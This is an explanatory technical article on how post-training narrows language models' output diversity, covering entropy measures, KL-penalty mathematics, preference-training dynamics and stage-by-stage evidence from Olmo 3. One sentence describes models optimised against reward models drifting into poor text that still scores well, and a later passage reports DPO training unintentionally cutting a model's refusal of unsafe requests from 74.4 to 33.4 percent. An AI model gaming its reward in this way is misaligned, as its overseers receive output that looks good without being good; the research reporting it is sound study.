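# Entropy reduction in language model post-training and its effects on diversity, calibration and traceability

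## Output distributions, entropy and the stages of post-training

A large language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of writing. They then train it further to follow instructions, satisfy human raters or pass automatic checks, and they call this later phase post-training. Post-training usually makes a model's output less varied. Twenty answers to one question from a post-trained model tend to resemble each other more than twenty answers from the same model before post-training. The probabilities have concentrated on fewer outcomes, which lowers the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Researchers also call this diversity loss, or "mode collapse" when it is severe.

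Besides style, the change affects how much a model's stories and ideas differ, which opinions appear in its answers to contested questions, and calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It also affects traceability. A watermark, for example, is a statistical signal in the choice of words, so it works only where the model could plausibly choose more than one word.

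### From a prompt to a sampled response

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore the probability of its first token times that of the second given the first, and so on. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt make up the output distribution. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^N sequences of length N, which is too many to list, so researchers study the distribution by sampling.

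Temperature is a setting that changes the token probabilities during sampling. The software divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and near zero the top token is almost always chosen. Higher values flatten the distribution. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach some share of the probability, such as 90 or 95 percent. Unlike post-training, neither setting changes the model's weights.

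Entropy puts a number on the spread. For a distribution with probabilities p it is

H = −Σ p log p,

measured in nats when the logarithm is the natural one. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Since few people have an intuition for nats, it helps to exponentiate. The result, exp(H), is the number of equally likely options that would carry the same uncertainty: a fair six-sided die gives exactly 6. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, apply this to generated text under the name branching factor. They average the entropy per token over the length of the response and exponentiate, which gives the effective number of plausible next tokens at a typical step.

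Take four candidate tokens, once with the probability spread out and once with nearly all of it on a single token:

| Probabilities | Temperature | Entropy (nats) | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| the same, sharpened to 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 2.9 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.18 |
| the same, flattened to 0.77, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 2 | 0.80 | 2.2 |

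In the concentrated case, the model effectively has barely more than one option. Doubling the temperature restores that number only partway to 3.6, by making all three unlikely tokens more probable, whether or not they make sense. The table also shows why comparing two models means little unless both ran at the same settings.

### The stages of post-training

A base model is trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever text it is given. A question can begin many kinds of document. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model continuing "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy, as on a quiz sheet.

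Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the data are now prompts paired with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for the field. Its SFT stage used about 13,000 training prompts, with answers written by hired labelers.

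Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores for its own responses instead of on examples to imitate. Ouyang's labelers ranked four to nine model responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a labeler would prefer. The language model then generated responses to new prompts, the reward model gave each a single score, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score rates a whole response relative to others but doesn't provide the correct answer.

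A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model optimised hard against it can drift into poorly written text that still scores well. Developers usually guard against this with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions. They keep a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage, called the reference model. For each response, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, multiply it by a strength β, and subtract the result from the reward. If a response has become ten times as probable, the penalty reduces its reward by 2.3β. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. In InstructGPT that starting point was the SFT model, so the penalty held the model near a distribution that fine-tuning had already reshaped, rather than near the base model's.

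Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the same kind of comparisons, which are pairs of chosen and rejected responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarises DPO as bypassing the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem as RLHF with fewer components.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems or instructions with a countable constraint. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name. Its method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, so the reward is binary and depends on whether the answer passes the check.

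Developers combine these stages in different ways. The Tülu 3 recipe ran SFT, then preference training, then RLVR. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes a newer pattern in which developers train several specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills into one student model. Not every recipe uses a KL penalty. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, for example, has none. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied this model family, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* "Post-training" therefore covers procedures with quite different objectives, and there is no reason to expect each of them to narrow a model equally.

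### Four quantities under one name

Much confusion in this subject comes from calling four different things "diversity".

Token entropy measures the spread over the next token at one point in the text. Response entropy measures the spread over complete outputs, and it equals the sum of the token entropies along a response, averaged over the responses the model might sample. It therefore depends heavily on length. A 200-token response at 0.17 nats per token carries about 34 nats, while a 20-token response at 1.28 nats per token carries about 26. The longer response can turn out in more ways, even though its model is far more predictable at each step. Dividing by length, as the branching factor does, removes this effect, but the resulting average does not show where in the response the choices occur. If a model opens with "Yes" or "No" at even odds and then produces a hundred tokens of justification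 that follow with certainty, its branching factor is about 1.007, close to the minimum of 1, even though two sampled answers contradict each other half of the time.

Token entropy can also be high when meaning varies little, because many wordings can carry one meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the question of France's capital. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over answers is 0.94 nats, which reflects real uncertainty about the capital. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" at the same probability, the entropy is unchanged, but 0.9 of the probability now belongs to one meaning. Adding up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing before computing the entropy gives 0.33 nats. Kuhn and colleagues call the result semantic entropy, and they group two answers together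 when each implies the other in the context of the question.

Variety of wording can thus be high while variety of meaning is low. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) describe an example from long before modern post-training, in which a technique meant to diversify a chatbot's replies produced "I haven't a clue" alongside "I don't know". Karouzos and colleagues report the same split on a larger scale in Olmo 3, where variety of wording held steady or rose through post-training while variety of meaning fell. To interpret a finding that a model has lost or kept its diversity, readers need to know which of the four quantities the researchers measured.

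### Measures of variety

Token entropy and the branching factor require access to the model's probabilities, while other measures need only the text it generates. Yang and colleagues estimate the branching factor from 50 sampled responses per prompt.

The oldest diversity measure in common use counts distinct n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. Li and colleagues divide the number of distinct words or word pairs by the total number of words generated. "The cat sat on the mat" has five distinct words out of six, so it scores 0.83 on single words. Longer texts score lower just because they repeat common words. Karouzos and colleagues therefore divide the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from random draws, which corrects for length but still doesn't measure meaning.

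Researchers mostly use embeddings to measure how much responses differ in meaning. An embedding model maps each text to a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The most widely used measure, mean pairwise distance, is one minus the cosine of the angle between two responses' vectors, averaged over every pair. It is zero when all the responses are identical. It is probably not the best embedding measure. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on collections in which they separately varied the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, and how far apart the categories lay. Several alternatives beat mean pairwise distance on all three. However, their collections held 10,000 items each, and a post-training study may compare only 16 responses to one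 prompt, so the ranking may not carry over.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts the way ecologists count species to give an effective number of different outputs. To compute the score, one fills an n-by-n table with the similarity of every pair of responses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues. These are never negative and sum to one, so they can be treated as probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy. It ranges from 1, when all n responses are the same, to n, when no two have anything in common. As the number of groups grows, the Vendi score reflects the increase more clearly than the average distance does. If a large sample divides evenly into two, four or eight unrelated kinds of response, the Vendi score is 2, 4 or 8, whereas the average distance is about 0.5, 0.75 or 0.88.

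The score depends on the similarity function, so responses that differ in plot but share a tone will look varied or uniform according to what the embedding captures. It also ignores quality, so sixteen unrelated, nonsensical responses would score very high. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using it alongside a quality measure.

Where a program can check answers, pass@k gives indirect evidence. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples for each problem, with n at least as large as k, counting the c correct ones, and computing

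pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k samples contains no correct one. With 2 correct answers in 10 samples, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 0.78. The formula assumes, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, that each sample is an independent draw from the model's output distribution.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@k if one produces more varied answers. Suppose that, on a test of two problems, one model solves each problem half of the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but with ten attempts the first model reaches 0.999 and the second stays at 0.5. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their code models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where varied attempts help and failed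 ones are not penalized. However, pass@k also depends on competence, so it can rise simply because a model gets better.

### When narrowing is a loss

A fall in any of these measures is not in itself a defect, because a base model also spreads its probability over errors and irrelevant text, and much of the variety lost in post-training was unwanted. Ouyang and colleagues asked the base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. It produced more story assignments instead of a story. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it gave four multiple-choice options, and they note that it answered that question properly only about half of the time. They picked these prompts to make a point, but labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's in 85 percent of comparisons across their wider test set.

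In the four-token example, the branching factor likewise falls from 3.6 to 1.18 whether the change is desirable or not. Raising the likeliest token's probability from 0.4 to 0.97 is the aim of training if the tokens begin four answers to a sum and only the likeliest is right, but if they begin four equally good names for a character in a story, the same change makes three good names rare.

On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones by measuring variety over all responses and then over only the correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues did this on six tasks and found that the share of the loss that remained among correct answers varied widely by task. Stories and contested questions can't be checked this way, so someone has to judge which of the missing answers were worth having.

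## Why training objectives concentrate probability

Each stage of post-training can narrow the output distribution, even though none is designed to lower entropy. This can happen either because the optimal solution is narrow or because of how training approaches it.

### Imitating a narrow source

SFT makes a model's outputs less varied when the training examples have little variety. The loss is the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the model's probability of the example response y to prompt x. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, write this loss as the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's, plus the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The loss is therefore lowest when the two distributions match, which makes the model's outputs exactly as varied as the data.

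A base model has learned from an enormous number of authors. SFT examples may come from a small team of writers who follow one style guide, or from a single larger model, and SFT then trains the model to imitate that source. Many datasets also pair each prompt with just one response, so any variety in the model's responses to that prompt has to carry over from other prompts or from the base model.

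Researchers can sometimes trace a language model's habit to its source. Many models write stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

In RLHF the target follows from the reward and the penalty. Fix one prompt, and let π(y) be the trained model's probability of response y, π_ref(y) the reference model's, and R(y) the reward. With a KL penalty of strength β, training maximises

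J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

The products π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) do not sum to one, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution. Call it π*. Then

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum lies at

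π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

This result is older than the debate about diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used it to ask whether a model would be varied if training worked perfectly. They compared two responses, for which Z cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β).

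The table applies this ratio to three pairs of answers. The last pair comes from a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, in which the reference model assigns the worse answer about 6.7 times the probability of the better one.

| β | Equally likely at first, rewards 0.1 apart | Equal rewards, reference probabilities 0.09 and 0.01 | Common answer with reward 0.75, rarer answer with reward 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
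| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 for the common answer |
| 0.132 | 2.1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | even |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 22 to 1 for the better answer |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 11 billion to 1 for the better answer |

A small difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability when β is small. Such small values are typical. Lambert gives a fixed 0.05 for open-instruct, a public training codebase, and notes that many RLVR recipes drop the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues treat 0.001 as common, and at that value a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. Comparing β across recipes can be misleading, though, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

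Readers may not notice any difference between two stories whose rewards differ by 0.1, but the optimal policy still gives the higher-reward story more probability. In the same way, a slight majority among raters can lead the model to produce the kind of output they prefer almost every time.

The middle column shows a different problem, which is that the objective preserves the imbalance between correct answers. Suppose the answers with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01 are both correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 0.90 of the probability lies on wrong answers that earn 0. At β = 0.05, the wrong answers have almost no probability left, and the correct ones end up at 0.9 and 0.1. Lowering β further removes more of the errors, but the first correct answer remains nine times as likely as the second.

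GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse follows from the objective itself under common settings. They call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability, so they count both problems as collapse. The model loses variety that the reference model had when small reward gaps produce enormous odds. If a 9-to-1 ratio between correct answers stays at 9 to 1, the model keeps an old imbalance but loses no variety among those answers.

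Huang and colleagues separate the two kinds of change with an identity. If a model answers correctly with probability ρ, its response entropy is

H = h(ρ) + ρH⁺ + (1 − ρ)H⁻,

where H⁺ is the entropy among correct responses, H⁻ the entropy among wrong ones, and h(ρ) the entropy of being right or wrong, which never exceeds 0.69 nats. In their experiments H⁻ was usually several times H⁺. Take 60 and 20 nats as an illustration. Raising accuracy from 30 to 80 percent lowers the total from about 49 nats to about 29, even if the variety among correct responses doesn't change at all. A fall in total entropy is therefore weak evidence of lost diversity on its own.

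### Full support with almost no variety

The same formula can seem to prove that collapse is impossible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes in a corollary that the trained model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution." Its argument is that if the reference model has full support, meaning it gives every output nonzero probability, then π* does too, because an exponential is never zero.

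The mathematics is right, but a model can keep full support and still lose most of its diversity. Imagine 1,000 responses that the reference model finds equally likely, one of which has a reward 0.1 higher than the rest. At β = 0.01, that response takes about 96 percent of the probability, and each of the other 999 keeps about 0.004 percent. All 1,000 remain possible, but the entropy falls from 6.9 nats to 0.48, which reduces the effective number of options from 1,000 to 1.6.

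Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a language model has full support over its vocabulary with or without a penalty, even when it has badly collapsed. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models had to choose evenly among options, and more than 94 percent of calls returned the same one. For some targets, the top option scored over 14 nats higher than the runner-up, which means odds of more than a million to one against the runner-up.

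A KL penalty limits how far the odds between two responses can move. With rewards between 0 and 1, the odds can change by a factor of at most exp(1/β). This limit is about 2.7 at β = 1, which protects most of the original variety, and about 485 million at β = 0.05.

### The direction of the penalty

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over responses sampled from the trained model. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over responses sampled from the reference model, so it heavily penalizes giving low probability to responses that were likely under the reference model. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering", so switching to forward KL looks like an obvious remedy for concentrated probability.

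GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from a special case. When a single bell curve is fitted to data with two humps, reverse KL settles on one hump, while forward KL stretches across both. A single curve cannot match the data, so the direction of the KL determines the kind of error. A large language model is flexible enough to match both humps under either direction, so the outcome depends on whether the target has two humps.

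Their solution for a forward penalty is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards again get the same multiplier, so 9 to 1 stays 9 to 1. Unequal rewards still favour the better response, though much less steeply. Take two equally likely responses that make up the model's whole output, with rewards 0.9 and 1.0. The forward solution gives odds of about 20 to 1 at β = 0.01 and 200 to 1 at β = 0.001, against 22,000 to 1 and more than 10⁴³ to 1 with the usual penalty. Changing direction therefore softens the concentration considerably at a given β, but a weak enough penalty produces it anyway.

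*Beyond Mode Collapse* disputes this diagnosis and attributes the loss of alternative solutions to reverse KL's mode seeking. It proposes a training method that approximates forward KL instead, but the method also aims for probabilities proportional to reward rather than exponential in it. Because both the KL direction and the target change, the results can't show which of the two was responsible.

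### Drift on the way to the optimum

The formula for π* gives the policy that perfect training would reach. An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that real training can concentrate probability further. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs collapsed onto a single number. Most settled on 1, which was already more likely under the base model.

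At the optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of the two numbers should be the same as in the base model. The formula explains a model that always answers 1 only if the base model already favored 1 that strongly, and it can't explain any run that settled on 2. Something in training must have added to the imbalance.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation by removing the penalty and following the updates. They treat each possible outcome i as one option with its own score and softmax probability pᵢ. Let aᵢ be the advantage of an outcome, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Small steps that increase expected reward then change each score at the rate pᵢaᵢ. The factor pᵢ appears because the model learns from an outcome only as often as it samples it. For any two outcomes,

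d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Equal rewards do not prevent probability from concentrating. The two correct answers from the earlier example, with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01, both have an advantage of 0.9, but the first answer's score rises at a rate of 0.081 and the second's at 0.009. As the more common answer gains probability, the model samples it more often, which makes its score rise faster. If one wrong answer holds the remaining 0.90 of the probability, following the equation until the model is right 90 percent of the time increases the ratio of the first correct answer's probability to the second's from 9:1 to about 70:1.

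Sinha and colleagues also tested this on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They trained the model with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each sampled response with others for the same prompt, and added a bonus for entropy. The model ended up going to the 35-path destination almost every time, even though it had found both early on, so the cause was not a failure to explore.

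The paper's title attributes the drift to expected return, which is a little too strong. A model that splits its answers evenly between two correct solutions earns the same expected reward as a model that always gives one of them. The drift comes from maximizing that reward with softmax scores and on-policy samples, so the same objective could, in principle, support a different update. A KL penalty pulls the ratio of the answers' probabilities back towards the reference model's. Sinha and colleagues say that it only opposes the drift and needs careful tuning. At a β of 0.001 the penalty is weak, and because its effect is also proportional to pᵢ, an answer that the model has almost stopped giving recovers slowly.

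Huang and colleagues identify sampling noise as another source of drift, one that requires no difference in reward or starting probability. They consider a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, all counted as equally good. The average update is zero, but each finite batch over-represents some responses by chance. Training on these samples slightly changes the model, which then generates the next batch.

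Suppose a model gives two answers at even odds, and one noisy update moves it to 60–40 in either direction with equal chance. Each answer's average probability is still 0.5, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. A single update can raise the entropy, but on average it falls, and these losses accumulate over many rounds, much as a small population loses gene variants by chance. The proof requires entropy to be a concave function of the model's parameters along each update (roughly, to curve downwards), which may not hold everywhere for a neural network.

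Huang and colleagues then gave every sample a reward of −1. Their theory predicts that expected entropy will still fall, driven by rare but large drops, even though punishing common responses the most should intuitively spread the distribution out. They report seeing such drops. They also found that techniques that reduce the noise in reinforcement learning updates led to smaller entropy losses at similar final rewards. This is good evidence that variance contributes to collapse, but it doesn't show how much it contributes in a typical training run.

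### Raters who prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the annotators whose preferences shape the reward. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and trust what is easy to read. If annotators share these habits, they will favour conventional text even when an unusual response is just as good. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias.

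They model it by adding a term to the reward:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + noise.

R_true is the real merit of the response. The base model's log-probability stands in for how typical the text is, and α measures how much raters care about that. Substituting this reward into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than one. The exponent γ acts like a sampling temperature of 1/γ, except that training builds it into the weights. If the odds between two equally good stories are 9 to 1 before training, they become 81 to 1 when γ is 2 and 729 to 1 when γ is 3. An unbiased reward would leave them at 9 to 1. Typicality bias should therefore reduce variety among equally good answers even with perfect optimisation.

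The evidence comes from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical response tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted α was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one large base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

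*Verbalized Sampling* makes a good case that the bias exists, but its size during actual training is much less certain. The fit used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so dividing 0.57 by a typical β does not give a usable γ. Responses matched on correctness can also differ in other merits. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more probable, so part of the measured α could be a reasonable preference for clarity.

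*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more ratings would not remove the bias, since even a perfectly estimated reward would include it. It also reports that some models are more varied than the distribution they should match, depending on the model and the dataset, so the bias does not always prevail. The bias also has no obvious role in RLVR, where a program that checks a sum does not assess writing style.

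### Preference pairs and rejected responses

DPO shares its theoretical optimum with RLHF, so the exponential effect of reward gaps and any bias in the ratings carry over. It adds a complication of its own. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, its loss is

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls whenever the gap between the two terms widens, and nothing in it requires the preferred response to become more likely. Suppose both responses start at 0.10. If the preferred one drops to 0.08 and the rejected one to 0.001, the gap grows by 4.4 nats and the loss improves. Meanwhile 0.119 of the probability has gone to responses that no rater compared.

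*Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that DPO tends to shift the probability of rejected responses more than that of preferred ones because the logarithm is steeper at low probabilities. Raising a preferred response from 0.10 to 0.15 widens the log-probability gap between the two by 0.41 nats, while lowering a rejected one from 0.10 to 0.05 widens it by 0.69, and the imbalance grows as the rejected response gets rarer. In experiments in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the rejected responses' implicit reward, which tracks how far their log-probability has moved from the reference model's, fell to −14.2. For the preferred responses it stayed within about 0.07 of zero, even though that version of DPO included an extra term to support them. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of both kinds of response fell on test data.

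The effect on diversity depends on where the displaced probability goes. Ren and Sutherland described a "squeezing effect", which *MaPPO* (2025) summarises as training that lowers the probability of every response except the most confident one. This can arise from softmax, because a step that lowers the log-probability of a rejected option raises the score of every other option in proportion to its current probability. If two other options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the first option's score rises twice as much and its lead grows, although no rater preferred it to the second.

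But preference training can also move probability away from the preferred answer. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, which rules out conflicts between training examples as the cause. The preferred answer's probability still dropped by at least 0.21 in every setting. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The researchers attribute this to the update following the difference between the two answers' internal representations. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so the shared part of their representations largely cancels, and what remains can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

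The same displacement can be harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to the same word with different capitals or spacing, so the answer hardly changed. The consequences can be serious with longer responses. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

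## How much entropy is lost, and at which stage

The training objectives explain why post-training can narrow a model's output, but not how much it does so in practice or which stage contributes most. The first public debate about this question was misguided because the participants misunderstood how OpenAI had trained the model they were discussing.

### An early dispute about the cause

The debate began with *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture who writes as Janus. It described strange behaviour in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?", the model replied almost every time that there was no one answer, often with more than 99 percent of the probability on a single next token. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it favoured 97, while an older base model spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the temperature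 to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the model produced gibberish rather than other sensible answers. When Janus rewrote a reply partway through, the model usually still reached much the same ending.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* originally blamed RLHF, but Janus later added a correction after several sources said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. A second post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 was gone, and on one prompt the base model had the lowest entropy of the models compared. The test used only a handful of prompts, mostly requests for random numbers, and an addendum noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had since shown lower entropy after RLHF. Still, the episode shows that a model can collapse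 without reinforcement learning.

A commenter on the second post objected that token entropy would miss the repetition in a model that ended every story with a wedding party but worded each one differently. The commenter suggested comparing embeddings of whole responses. The post's author had already tried this but gave up because the embedding model gave large distances for similar texts.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT and RLHF models directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. The RLHF models coped better with inputs unlike the training data, but their output was less varied. This revived the suspicion that RLHF reduces diversity, but comparing the two models can't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

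### The fall in the branching factor

Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions, news writing, stories, writing with certain words banned, and prompts made of random characters. They sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Post-training made the branching factor two to five times smaller overall, and up to ten times smaller at the first few positions of a response, for example falling from 12 to 1.2. The researchers also varied model size, model generation and the amount of information in the prompt. Post-training had the largest effect of the four, about 80 percent of the total on every task.

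Post-training does not cause all of the narrowing within a response. The branching factor usually falls as the text gets longer, even in base models and even when the prompt is random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own words. Tokens in a long response are therefore more predictable on average than tokens in a short one. A comparison between a base model that writes short responses and an assistant that writes long ones needs to use the same token positions, to avoid mistaking an effect of length for an effect of training.

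The sharp drop at the start suggests that the opening words matter a great deal. A response that begins with "Sure" already sounds like an assistant, and a base model continuing from that opening may be just as predictable as a post-trained one. To test this, Yang and colleagues let the base model Llama-3-70B write most of the text, and had the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supply a single word wherever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor fell. The researchers take this as support for the idea that post-training mostly steers a model toward low-entropy continuations it could already produce.

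That may well be right, but the experiment inserts words exactly where the base model is least certain. Part of the fall in entropy could come from bypassing those uncertain choices, regardless of which words are inserted. Inserting ordinary words, unlike an assistant's, at the same points would distinguish the two explanations.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the stage responsible, using story writing as the task. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3 percent and DPO by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion version, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent for SFT. In a third set of checkpoints, from an open RLHF project, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF) each lowered it further to 2.17. When these figures are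 converted back to entropy, SFT accounts for about 87 percent of the loss. A variant of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest outputs preserved some of the breadth that ordinary DPO removed. The larger drop came from SFT in two of the three pipelines and from DPO in the other, so it is hard to attribute the loss mainly to one algorithm.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The most detailed stage-by-stage evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They drew 16 responses to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and measured diversity mainly by the mean pairwise distance between the responses' embeddings. Where a model wrote out its reasoning first, they compared only the final answers.

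The checkpoints form three lines, all trained from one base model. The Think models reason at length before answering, and their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two teacher models. The Instruct models answer directly, and their training data come from a wider mix of sources. Both lines then go through DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO, so reinforcement learning starts from the base model.

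| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RLVR | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

*All figures are percentages of the base model's diversity of meaning, averaged over the 15 tasks.*

Think loses nearly all of its lost entropy during SFT, while Instruct loses entropy in two steps and ends with slightly less. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since Think learned to imitate only two related teachers. They advise developers who value variety to draw SFT data from a larger and more diverse set of teachers.

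The explanation is plausible, but the table's comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The two lines also differ in starting point and response format, and no experiment in this study varied the number of teachers alone. Instruct's developers began its SFT from the Think checkpoint that had just finished SFT, rather than from the base model. The 38 percent is therefore the loss that remained after a second round of fine-tuning had recovered a median of 40 percent of the earlier loss. This means that SFT on a broad mix of data can restore some of the entropy that earlier SFT removed.

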